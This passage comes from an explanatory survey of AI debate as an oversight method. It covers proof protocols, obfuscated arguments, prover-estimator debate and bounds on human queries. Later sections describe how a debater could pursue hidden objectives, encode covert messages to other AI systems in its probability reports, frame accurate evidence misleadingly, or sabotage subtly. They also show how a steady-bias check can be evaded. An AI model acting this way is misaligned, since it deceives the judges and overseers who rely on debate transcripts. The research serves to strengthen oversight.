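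If either debater picks its number uniformly at random, the result in step 2 is uniformly random, whatever the other debater does. Alice can therefore no longer choose which borderline studies to exclude. She can only misstate the probabilities, which Bob can challenge. If she says that three quarters of people would call a certain study flawed and Bob disagrees, the judge asks a sample of people and checks whether the share who call it flawed is close to three quarters.

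Alice can still cheat a little. No survey can measure a probability exactly, so she can shift each one by less than the tolerance. In a computation with *T* steps, shifts as small as 1/*T* may add up to a large change in the final result. The theorem therefore needs a condition on *M*, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition. For some number *K*, replacing *O* with any other oracle *O*′ must satisfy

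|P(*M* says yes with *O*) − P(*M* says yes with *O*′)| < *K* × (the largest difference between *O* and *O*′ in the probability of "yes" on any one question).

A small *K* means that small errors in the answers affect the conclusion only slightly. Suppose a plan involves asking 1,000 people a yes-or-no question, and each answer has an independent 0.1% chance of being recorded wrongly. The errors change the expected share of "yes" answers by at most 0.1 percentage points. But if the plan depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, a single error reverses the result, and the recorded result is right only about 57% of the time. The paper argues that asking people a question whose answer is this fragile is hardly meaningful.

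When the condition holds, the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate and taking a majority vote raises that probability. The number of human judgments is proportional to *K*² and doesn't grow with *T*. Every computation meets the condition for some *K* roughly as large as *T*, but the protocol saves work only when *K* is much smaller than the square root of *T*.

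A constant number of judgments can still be very large. The paper sets *d* to 150*K*, rounded up, and has the judge collect 192*d*² log 100 answers to the disputed question, or about 20 million when *K* = 1. A tighter proof might need far fewer, but the tolerance is 1/(4*d*), or one part in 600, and any survey that precise needs hundreds of thousands of answers. In practice, developers would probably have to use a model of human raters for this check or accept a much looser tolerance.

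### What the theorems count as correct

In these theorems, the correct answer is by definition whatever *M* outputs when it runs with *O*. The proofs show that the honest debater can make the verdict match that output. In the restaurant example, the output is something like the judge's considered judgment, the answer the judge would reach by following the plan to the end and answering every question along the way. The proofs don't show that this judgment is true.

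Suppose that in some of the caffeine trials, students could tell whether they had been given regular coffee or decaf, and that raters consistently fail to see this as a flaw. Bob objects that these trials should be excluded. The judge asks the raters, they approve the trials, and Bob loses. Under the definition, Alice was the honest debater. The theorem would also hold for better raters, but the "correct" answer would be different. The 2024 version of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* explains that real people have to answer the judge's questions because the aim is for trained models to make decisions "that actual humans would agree with".

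The Lipschitz condition gives some protection against human error. If people's answers differ from those of an ideal rater by at most one percentage point on every question, and *K* is 5, the probability of a final "yes" changes by less than five points. But the bound depends on the largest difference on any question, so it is useless if 90% of people give the wrong answer to even one question that *M* might ask. The paper leaves open what debate can do with an oracle that is wrong on some questions, and later work has begun to model where those errors might occur.

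### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define the Debate Query Complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect, in the debate and the original input together, to be sure of the right verdict. They assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no errors.

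They describe a computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. A problem that a circuit can solve has a Debate Query Complexity of at most

log₂(number of gates) + 3.

The proof uses cross-examination. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he thinks is wrong. If the circuit has 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means, one bit for the output that Alice gave it, and two bits for its inputs. These 23 bits are enough to check the gate. Alice still has to write more than a million bits, but the judge ignores nearly all of them.

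In an older kind of protocol, the debaters trace a path through the circuit from its output back to an input, which uses about one bit per layer. For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates in 1,024 layers, that is 1,025 bits instead of 23.

The main theorem is that the problems a judge can decide by reading O(log *n*) bits, meaning at most some constant times log *n*, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by letting the algorithm use a polynomial-length piece of advice that depends only on the length of the input. To prove one direction, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with an ordinary debate and a polynomial-time judge, as in the 2018 theorem. They have Alice, rather than the judge, write out the judge's whole computation as a circuit, and let Bob point to a faulty gate. If the circuit has *n*³ gates, the judge reads at most 3 log₂ *n* + 3 bits. In the other direction, a judge who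 reads so few bits can look at only a polynomial number of possible places, so a polynomial-size table can list everything the judge might do and serve as the advice.

For an input of *n* = 1,000,000 bits, the judge needs at least about 20 queries to decide any problem that depends on every bit, and at most 63 if the problem has a circuit with *n*³ gates. Even 63 is remarkably few, but the paper's conclusion that around 20 queries are enough, however complex the problem is, is too optimistic as a general claim. Letting the judge pick bits at random can lower the minimum by at most three queries. It would also be hard to prove that a problem in NP needs many more queries than the minimum. Proving that one needs log₂ *n* + 6 queries would show that any circuit for it has at least 8*n* gates, and the best lower bound that the paper cites for such problems is about 5*n*.

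Because the judge reads so few bits, misreading even one can change the verdict. Suppose Alice is lying and Bob points to the faulty gate, but the judge misreads one of the 20 bits that identify it. The judge then inspects a different gate, probably finds nothing wrong and rules for Alice. If the judge misreads each bit with probability 1%, the chance of reading all 23 correctly is about 79%. Rereading the bits can correct this kind of error.

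Debate doesn't correct a judge's false beliefs. Suppose a plan calls for 10,000 human judgments, and the judge would get 100 of them wrong every time. Bob chooses which step the judge checks, so if Alice records the true answer everywhere, he can point to any of those 100 and win. A random check would hit one of them only 1% of the time. Alice does better to record the answers this judge would give, including the wrong ones. The debate then produces whatever the plan outputs with 100 wrong answers in it. If the plan takes an average, the result may still be close to the truth, but if it is a chain of deductions, one wrong answer may ruin it.

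### Doing without the second debater

Chen and colleagues show that a plan that tolerates errors doesn't need a second debater. They object that debate requires two equally capable AI systems, at least one of which is truthful. They avoid the 2025 impossibility result by considering only ε-robust computations, whose output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. They argue that plans based on human judgment should be robust anyway, since people make mistakes. Designers might make a plan robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

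One of their protocols has three steps.

1. The AI runs the plan, lists every question to *O* with its answer, and sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. It can't change the list afterwards without the judge noticing.
2. The AI proves that the plan gives the claimed result if the answers on the list are right. Standard methods work here because this part of the computation no longer uses the oracle.
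3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, the AI reveals them, and the judge puts those questions to *O*.

If the claimed result is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers on the list must be false, because fewer false answers could not have changed the result. The chance that the judge's random sample misses all of them is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 14%. If ε is 1%, the judge asks 200 questions, whether the plan has 10,000 steps or ten million. The deterministic debate with cross-examination needs only one question, so doing without an opponent takes more human time.

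Robustness also helps when people are wrong. If *O* gives the wrong answer to at most a fraction ε of the plan's questions, the output is the same as with a perfect judge, so the protocol leads to the true answer provided the plan is sound. But a majority vote won't remove a mistake that most people share, and a false belief that affects many questions can easily push the error rate above ε.

Chen and colleagues have another protocol for oracles whose answers are the values of a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so the judge needs only one query, at a random point, to catch a false list of answers almost every time. A database can be put into this form, but nobody has shown that human judgment can.

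The three-step protocol works only against an AI that cannot break the cryptography. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes this weakness for robust computations by relying on developers' ability to save the AI's state, ask a question, then restore that state and ask a different one. The AI never learns what else the judge asked, so it can't adjust its answers to fit. The number of questions to the oracle is still proportional to 1/ε. The method fails if the AI can store notes somewhere that the rewinding doesn't erase.

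Guan and colleagues tested this on a computer. Their oracle was an image classifier like the judge in the 2018 digit experiment. The verifier made a median of about 76 queries, even for computations that would otherwise need 2²⁶ (about 67 million). It also saved time once a computation had more than about seven million oracle calls. The circuits they tested were robust by design, and Chen and colleagues leave it to future work to find out which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

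*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proposes a method that needs neither an honest opponent nor a robust plan. Whoever answers a question digitally signs the answer, so the AI cannot misreport it. A judge can then verify any computation quickly, under a standard cryptographic assumption. But the AI needs a signature for every answer it uses, so it cannot rely on its own predictions of what people would say. A human oracle has to answer every question in the plan, and the judge saves only the time it would take to ask them all again.

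## Arguments too complex to refute, and protocols that limit them

Doubly-efficient debate works because Alice can write out every step of her argument and Bob can find a wrong step by redoing the work. Both may be impossible when an AI system reaches its answer by shortcuts. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers a system that has learned shortcuts from an enormous body of training data. The system can answer a question in a few steps, but a version of its reasoning that people could check would be far too long to write.

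The natural remedy is to write out only the part in dispute. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and each summarizes 1,000 smaller steps that a person could judge. The full version has a million steps. If Alice expands only the step that Bob doubts, she writes 2,000. The reduction grows quickly with more levels, but the method depends on Bob doubting the right step.

### The human debates of 2020

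*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics problems. The debaters knew some physics. The judges were online workers who had answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but missed at least one easy physics question, so the debaters' problems were hard for them.

New rules fixed several early failures. One debate question was how the water level changes when floating icebergs melt, depending on what is frozen inside them. Barnes told Filan (2021) in a podcast interview that a debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of an argument and the ice plus its air bubble in another. With AI debaters, the opponent could question a saved copy of the speaker from earlier in the debate, which couldn't fit its answer to the later argument. Human debaters can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of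 the debate answered instead. Dishonest debaters had also been steering the debate in circles, so another rule made debaters give up a little of their score to choose the next topic.

Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake. They called this an obfuscated argument and described how to construct one in formal logic. They found no rule that stopped debaters from using this tactic.

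Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim *F*, say that the water level rises when a floating block of ice melts. She picks some technical statement *A* that Bob thinks is as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Together these imply *F*, so at least one of them is false. Only one is, because logicians count "if *A* then *F*" as true whenever *A* is false. Bob can't tell which one is false because he doesn't know whether *A* is true. Alice then supports each statement in the same way, with a new fifty-fifty statement for each. A true statement splits into two true ones, and a false statement splits into one true and one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, exactly one of which is false, and Bob can only say that each is about 99.9% likely to be true.

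In ordinary language, Alice picks sub-claims that an honest debater might make, each probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. After she has done this many times, either she is defending something true or she has enough false premises to support nearly any conclusion. Barnes and Christiano believed they could do this for all the physics questions they had studied.

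Now suppose that the judge would answer every one of the 1,024 small questions correctly, but Bob can send the judge only one of them. Unless he picks the single false statement, the judge confirms what Alice said and she wins. If Bob could win just by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere, a dishonest Bob could win the same way against a sound argument with 1,024 steps. In 1,023 debates out of 1,024, the judge sees the same thing whether the argument is flawed or sound: a long argument, a vague accusation, and one step that turns out to be fine. A judge who checked every step would reach the right answer, but nobody can show the judge which step is false.

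The honest arguments in the physics debates were also long and fragile. Two of them had about 30 statements each when less than half of the argument had been written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a statement to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish only arguments that are small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that they fail only if they contain many flaws. They expected this limit to reduce the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to MA, the class whose "yes" answers have a proof short enough to write out and check in polynomial time using random numbers.

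There is little experimental evidence that debaters can make arguments too complex to refute. Barnes told Filan that the group hadn't robustly shown it. They had written several such arguments and judged that someone with practice could learn to produce them well. They also hadn't systematically tested whether other physicists could find the flaws. The logical construction is sound, but the debates don't measure how often a real dishonest debater would succeed.

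### Can Bob show that Alice is bluffing?

The clearest example uses a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Alice claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into intervals, and says that no interval contains one. Bob can run a quick test that proves her wrong, but to identify an interval that contains a factor, he would have to factor the number, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, since Bob could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. In a physics debate, however, Bob may suspect a flaw only because he has solved many problems and feels that Alice's approach is needlessly messy.

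*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way for Bob to expose the bluff. He multiplies two primes he has chosen, shows the product to a fresh copy of Alice, and asks about an interval he knows contains a factor. If she again says there is none, he has caught her claiming knowledge she doesn't have.

This requires Bob to make up questions that look like the real ones and whose answers he secretly knows. For some problems based on cryptographic hash functions, making up such questions is as hard as solving the original problem. One reader pointed out that the fresh copy could say "I don't know." The reply was that Bob would then need to show that the two questions were equally hard, and that nobody knew how to state such a condition usefully.

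### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presents a protocol in which Alice, the prover, makes claims and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely they are to be true. He doesn't have to find the flaw in her argument.

1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no." Bob states the probability that the answer is "yes."
2. Alice splits the current claim into a few sub-claims. She also says whether Bob's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right.
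3. Bob estimates how likely the sub-claims are to be true, including how they depend on one another.
4. The protocol works out what these new estimates imply for the claim and compares the result with Bob's earlier estimate. Alice gains points if the two differ in the direction she named, and loses points if they differ in the other direction.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim for which she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong, and the debate continues from step 2 with that sub-claim.
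6. In the last round, the judge answers the remaining question, and the protocol compares Bob's estimate with the judge's answer.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. In each round her gain is

stake × *a* × (new probability − Bob's earlier estimate),

where *a* is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right." In the last round, the judge's answer, counted as 1 or 0, takes the place of the new probability. The stake grows by a fixed factor each round. Alice also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger the more probability Bob gives to her answer.

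Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten sub-claims that must all be true. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the claim a 0% chance of being true. He says that exactly one sub-claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. She then picks a sub-claim and says that Bob's 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten she is right and gains 0.1 of the stake, and one time out of ten she loses 0.9 of it, so on average she gains nothing. She could expect to gain only if she knew more than Bob about where the flaw is.

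*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves a general version of this. For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob whose estimates she cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth, and he needs only a limited multiple of her computing power. The proof starts with a Bob who guesses blindly and corrects him whenever Alice's choices reveal a pattern in his mistakes. Nobody could run this procedure in practice because it uses the true answers, so training would have to find a good Bob another way. The multiple also contains the factor 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of sub-claims at each step, and this factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims.

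### Stability

A dishonest Bob can use the same estimates against a true claim. If all ten sub-claims are true, he can still say that exactly one is false. He is completely wrong about the main claim but only ten percentage points off on each sub-claim, so an honest Alice has little to gain from challenging any of them. If she challenges one and has to split it into ten again, Bob can shrink his error to one point on each part.

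The protocol therefore works only for arguments that small errors don't overturn. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε when each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. If ten sub-claims must all be true, ρ is 10. If the conclusion needs only a majority of them, ρ can be much smaller, and Bob has to be badly wrong about some sub-claim to lie about the conclusion. The stake grows by a factor of ρ each round, so that what Alice wins when Bob's error is exposed outweighs her earlier losses.

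The designer has to choose ρ in advance. If Alice is honest but her argument is less stable than ρ allows, she may lose. A larger ρ admits more arguments, but it shrinks her reward for a correct answer to a smaller fraction of the final stake, 1/ρ^(*d*+1) for a debate with *d* levels, so training needs more debates to detect that reward.

Even with stable arguments, the guarantee holds only on average. Bob's estimates must be good over the training questions overall, but they may be poor on a particular question, and a false answer may then get Alice a high score. Training would still favour honesty, because lying lowers Alice's average score.

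The guarantee also concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, here Alice, commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best reply. For every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who keeps her average score low, but he may have to play quite differently against a different Alice. The paper therefore recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he can adapt to her.

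Under these conditions, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly in every such equilibrium. Alice must be able to answer every sub-question that might come up, and her decompositions must be stable. Each condition may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of questions. With ρ = 4 and five levels, a guarantee of 95% correct answers allows each condition to fail on only about one question in 410,000.

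### Barnes's objection

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the mathematics but thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and found the paper's title a bit misleading. Barnes described two remaining hopes. One is that the problem is rare in practice, because obfuscated arguments are hard to build or because true answers usually have compact and stable arguments. The other is a protocol that can determine whether the debaters understand a subject well enough to notice which part of an argument is flawed.

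Irving agreed and added that later experiments had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem. He hoped for more debates with human participants and for datasets designed to test for obfuscation.

Another researcher, Jacob Pfau, asked why the result wasn't a bigger advance, since obfuscation could now stop an honest Alice from winning (a failure of completeness) but could no longer help a dishonest Alice win (a failure of soundness). Barnes replied that obfuscation had always been a problem of completeness, because ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated gives soundness but makes many true answers lose. Barnes thinks the new protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020.

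Barnes seems right, because the honest physics arguments of 2020 were long chains in which almost any error would have been fatal, and stability excludes such chains. Whether that matters in practice depends on how often a true answer also has a sturdier argument, a question Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open. Barnes allowed that the debaters in 2020 might have found such arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

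*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests requiring debaters to prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and to debate only claims that rest on noisy evidence. This would help with proofs, but a long chain of informal reasoning about an iceberg is neither a mathematical claim nor one that rests on noisy evidence.

### Letting Bob reject fragile arguments

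In 2026, Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice splits a claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Bob can then either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, in which case she loses at once, or pick a sub-claim for the next round. At the bottom level the judge answers the remaining question, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

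Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them, or two thirds, qualify. If the assumption is in fact unjustified, at most 49 papers qualify, so she is lying about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, his chance of finding a lie is at least 17/66, or about 26%. With a large number of papers, Alice must be lying about at least one sixth of them, and Bob's chance is at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. ρ is the inverse of this minimum chance, here 4.

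If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 papers qualify, a single lie would reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Bob can reject the argument without checking any of them unless the designer has allowed a ρ of 50 or more.

| What Alice claims about 99 papers | Fewest lies that could reverse the result | Chance that one random check finds a lie | ρ | ρ⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
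| All 99 qualify, and a majority is enough | 50 | 51% | about 2 | about 30 |
| 66 qualify, and a majority is enough | 17 | 26% | about 4 | about 1,000 |
| 50 qualify, and a majority is enough | 1 | 2% | 50 | about 310 million |
| All 99 qualify, and the conclusion needs all of them | 1 | 1% | 99 | about 9.5 billion |

For other ways of combining sub-claims, ρ is a quantity that complexity theorists call fractional block sensitivity. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if changing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, keeping the total as small as possible while making the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. That total is ρ. He then picks one sub-claim, choosing each with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her lies would reverse it, so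 her lies form a sensitive block. Their weights therefore add up to at least 1, and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example with 66 papers, he gives each paper a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

Bob doesn't need to know which sub-claims are true. He only has to understand how the conclusion depends on them.

When Bob reaches a lie, Alice has to defend it in the next round with another set of sub-claims, and the same reasoning applies to those. The probability that he reaches a lie the judge can see within *d* levels is at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/1,024. An exhaustive search would have to examine 99⁵ final questions, or about 9.5 billion, whereas about 3,100 repetitions of the debate would catch a lying Alice with 95% probability. Repetition doesn't put an honest Alice at risk, because she never loses if her argument is stable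 and she can answer all the sub-questions.

The protocol doesn't make obfuscated arguments easier to refute. In the ten-round argument from formal logic, each claim rests on two statements that must both be true, so ρ is 2 and Bob has grounds to object only if the limit is below 2. Otherwise, his chance of reaching the false statement is 1/2¹⁰, the same as picking one of the 1,024 statements at random.

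### Dominant strategies and the limit on any protocol

In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. In the new protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. An honest Alice with a stable argument wins against every Bob, and Bob's way of picking sub-claims gives him at least a 1/ρ^*d* chance of winning against every lying Alice. In a single debate, a Bob who knew where the lie was could do better by going straight to it. The prescribed strategy wins almost certainly only when the debate is repeated often enough. The guarantee also holds for each question rather than on average. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* argues that training can reach this kind of equilibrium much more reliably.

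The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgment only by asking questions. If even the best way of splitting up a claim has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ at every step, and all the final questions are different, then finding out whether the claim is true takes on the order of ρ^*d* questions. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 5 levels, Bob and the judge together need at least 820 questions to be right at least 90% of the time. In the proof, Bob is honest and sees the entire argument in advance, and Alice may say anything.

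This is because there is always some set of changed answers that would reverse the conclusion but that a checker who asks fewer questions would probably miss. The bound counts both the questions people answer and Bob's own predictions of human answers, so it also applies to doubly-efficient debate. That protocol needs only one human answer, but the debaters first have to work through all the final questions.

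Every theoretical protocol for debate so far has treated human judgment as a black box of this kind. Doing better would require knowing something about how the answers are related, so that one answer reveals something about others nobody has asked for. The proof of Shamir's theorem uses a program's code for this, but no such code is available for human judgment. The paper suggests that a protocol might instead exploit Alice's limited computing power, or the fact that Bob can solve the same problems she can. Barnes hopes for a protocol that recognises when debaters really understand a subject. This idea is similar, because a Bob with real understanding knows more than he could learn by asking separate questions.

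### Correlated errors

Brown-Cohen and Irving propose to make fragile arguments stable by collecting many independent pieces of evidence for each sub-claim and taking a majority vote. The protocol cannot check that the pieces are independent. Scientific papers, for example, often share data and methods, so they may also share mistakes.

A forum note, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, examines what happens when errors in the evidence aren't independent. Suppose Alice offers eleven pieces of evidence, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, and adding more evidence quickly lowers that rate. If all the pieces rely on the same flawed source, they are all wrong together, so the majority is wrong 10% of the time however many she adds. Even if the correlation between errors is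 only 0.01, no amount of evidence is worth more than about 100 independent pieces. A judge who examined the pieces one at a time would find the same 10% error rate whether or not the errors were correlated.

This undermines the proposed way of creating stability, but not stability itself. The July 2026 revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which corrects an error in the original main theorem, limits only how often each sub-claim may be wrong and allows the errors to coincide in any way. For the eleven pieces of evidence, the worst pattern is for exactly six to fail at a time. The majority is then wrong about 18% of the time, nearly twice as often as with the shared source, which the note presented as the worst case. The bound ρε covers this pattern, since ρ is 11/6 here. Bob's chance of catching a lie in the 2026 protocol also doesn't depend on how Alice arranges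 her lies.

But without independence, more evidence no longer makes up for errors, and each level of the debate can make them worse. In the example with 66 of 99 papers, 17 wrong answers reverse one vote. If every claim depends on such a vote, 17⁵ wrong answers can reverse the final conclusion over five levels, which is about 1.4 million out of 9.5 billion, or 0.015%. Bob has a reasonable chance of exposing Alice if she is lying about these answers, but if the judge believes the same wrong answers, Bob gains nothing by reaching one, because the judge will confirm it. The wrong answers would have to fall in particular places, but Alice has some control over which places those are because she chooses how to split the claims.

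## What debaters can still choose when the verdict is right

Suppose debate works as intended, so that true claims win and false ones lose. Alice correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, and Bob argues that it is safe. Alice could report that three bearings have corroded, that the last inspection was eighteen months late and that the owner twice postponed repairs. Or she could report the same three corroded bearings, but add that lorry traffic has doubled since the bridge opened and that two hard winters left a lot of salt on the road. Every statement in both reports is true, and the judge rules "unsafe" either way. But the first report leaves the judge thinking that the owner neglected the bridge, while the second suggests bad luck.

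Bob has no reason to correct either impression. His reward depends only on the verdict about safety, and bringing up the traffic himself would give the judge another reason to think the bridge unsafe.

Debate can therefore converge on a single outcome only in a limited sense. Alice's chance of winning is the same in every equilibrium, but her arguments may differ. If both reports win 95% of the time, training on verdicts gives her no reason to prefer either, and even a slight preference for blaming the owner decides which one she gives. At best, training determines the verdict, while the judge's other beliefs may depend on habits Alice picked up in earlier training or on a goal of her own.

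### Winning and something else

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe this freedom formally. A debater has a task objective Φ, which here is its chance of winning, and may also have a latent objective Ψ, which is some other effect of the debate. It tries to maximise

Φ + λΨ,

where λ is the weight it gives to the latent objective. A strategy is task-admissible if its expected Φ is at least some threshold γ. The danger is that many strategies pass this threshold, and the debater picks among them for the sake of Ψ. In the bridge example, which comes from Holland and colleagues, Alice's task is to show that the bridge is unsafe, and her latent objective is to point towards neglected maintenance.

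Proving anything about what debaters can still choose when the verdict is right requires a latent objective that can be measured. The objective used here is the amount of information, in bits, that the debate reveals about a hidden hypothesis *Q*, which the judge has not asked about. For example, if *Q* is that there was neglect, and the judge starts out thinking this is as likely as not, there is one bit to learn, and a debate that settles the matter reveals all of it.

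### A message in the probabilities

The proof concerns the stochastic-oracle protocol, in which Alice states a probability of "yes" for each entry in the record and Bob can challenge it. Alice has much less freedom than in an ordinary debate because she can't choose her evidence or wording. An honest Alice estimates each probability by averaging many simulated human judgments. A biased Alice does the same, then adds a small amount Δ to every estimate if *Q* is true and subtracts Δ if *Q* is false.

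For the least sensitive plans that the theorem covers (*K* = 1), Alice can safely use any bias Δ below 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. Both debaters work from noisy estimates, so Bob challenges her only when their numbers differ by at least 1/300. If the plan would say "yes" two thirds of the time, the theorem implies that Alice wins between 65.4% and 68% of debates, with or without this bias. With a much larger bias, she would lose the debate. At Δ = 1/300, for example, Bob would challenge her about half the time in every round.

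The bias makes "yes" slightly more or less common in the record, which reveals information about *Q*. Holland and colleagues prove that this information grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds, until little is left to learn. They assume that the judge is really uncertain about *Q* and that no step is nearly certain to come out one way, because such steps leave little room for a bias.

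This happens slowly. Suppose every true probability is one half, Alice uses a bias of 1/2,400, and a reader knows both facts. After 1,000 rounds, the reader can guess *Q* correctly 51% of the time. This rises to 60% after 100,000 rounds, 80% after a million and over 99% after ten million.

A person who didn't know what to look for would learn nothing from a few hundred extra "yes" entries in a record of a million, and a judge who checks only disputed steps wouldn't read most of the record. Holland and colleagues say their measure concerns the information available to the judge, whether or not the judge notices it or interprets it correctly. The proof is therefore better evidence that a debater could send a covert message, perhaps to another AI system that reads the transcript later, than that a debater could mislead a human judge. Holland and colleagues also mention the possibility of measuring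 how close the judge's beliefs come to those the debater wants the judge to have. That measure would fit the two bridge reports better, but their theorems don't cover it.

A challenge from Bob can make the leak worse because it reveals the exact probability that Alice stated, while the judge normally sees only the entries in the record. Suppose Alice averages 1,000 judgments, so an honest estimate is always a whole number of thousandths, and she adds 0.0003 if *Q* is true and subtracts it if *Q* is false. An estimate of 0.600 then becomes 0.6003 or 0.5997, and anyone who knows the code can read the answer from the last digit. Rounding the reports would remove this code. Holland and colleagues list a change in reporting precision among the possible remedies, along with shorter debates and restricted access to transcripts, but warn that each could also affect whether the verdicts are right.

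### Checking for a steady bias

Rewarding Alice for accurate probabilities may not be enough, because she might value her latent objective more than the reward she loses by misreporting. Holland and colleagues instead give Bob a new kind of challenge. He can claim that Alice's reports have been biased in one direction over the last *W* rounds. The judge then collects human answers for all *W* rounds and averages Alice's errors, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. She loses if the average is at least 1/(4*d*√*W*) in either direction, where *d* is 150*K*, as before.

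Honest errors go both ways and mostly cancel out, but a steady bias adds up, so a longer window can expose a smaller bias. When the correct answer is "yes," an unbiased Alice still wins at least 60% of the time. An Alice with a steady bias of 1/(*d*√*W*) or more wins less than 1% of the time.

The check requires a lot of work from the judge, though the debaters do no extra sampling in each round. With *K* = 1, the window must be longer than 256 rounds for the guarantee to cover any of the biases that were safe under the old rules. At that length, one challenge requires about 11 billion human answers, compared with about 20 million for a challenge to one step.

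A fixed-length window also only slows the leak. If Alice keeps her bias just below 1/(*d*√*W*), the information she can reveal still grows in proportion to *T*/(*d*²*W*). To keep it below a given level, developers would have to lengthen the window in proportion to the debate. The number of human judgments would then grow with the length of the plan, which this protocol was supposed to prevent.

Holland and colleagues acknowledge that the check limits the one strategy they studied and doesn't make transcripts confidential. Alice could raise her odd-numbered reports and lower her even-numbered ones when *Q* is true, and do the reverse when it is false. Her errors would then nearly cancel out over any long window, but a reader who knew the pattern would learn just as much. The check also doesn't limit the choice between the two bridge reports, in which every statement is accurate.

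### Tasks with many acceptable answers

A debater may have this kind of freedom even if nobody reads the debate. Suppose someone asks a program to find one misprint in a book with two equally long volumes, one of which contains three times as many misprints as the other. The program looks at random places until it finds one. Its answer is always correct, but 75% of the time it comes from the worse volume, so it is also evidence about which volume has more misprints, which nobody asked. Holland and colleagues give a mathematical version, a search through a list with several correct answers. They add that a program could send a message by searching one half of the list slightly more often than the other, and every answer would still be correct.

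For a yes-or-no question, developers can discard the transcript and keep only the verdict. When only one verdict is right, a correct verdict can't also carry a message from the debaters. Keeping only the answer doesn't prevent such messages when the answer is a program or a research plan, because debaters can choose among many valid ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute expects the number of valid answers to such open-ended requests to grow exponentially with the length of the request. In its May 2025 research agenda, the institute also notes that debate currently aims at correctness rather than honesty, and lists a formal definition of honesty as an open problem.

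The gap matters for arguments that a system trained by debate is safe to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines such an argument for an AI agent that does research in an isolated datacentre and sends back a paper. Developers would need to show that training reaches an approximate equilibrium, that the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases in any such equilibrium, and that so few errors can't add up to a disaster. They would also run several debates on questions such as "are there untrue claims in this paper?" and use the paper only if it passed them all.

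A true but misleading sentence is not an error in this sense, so capping the error rate doesn't limit how many such sentences the agent can write. Buhl and colleagues concede in a footnote that these debates might miss subtly misleading claims and poor framing. Debating each of the agent's actions while it prepares the paper would help somewhat. Buhl and colleagues also worry about subtle sabotage over long periods, and propose resetting the datacentre after each paper so that the agent has fewer chances to coordinate its choices. But copies of the same system might make similar choices without communicating.

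### Making the choice random

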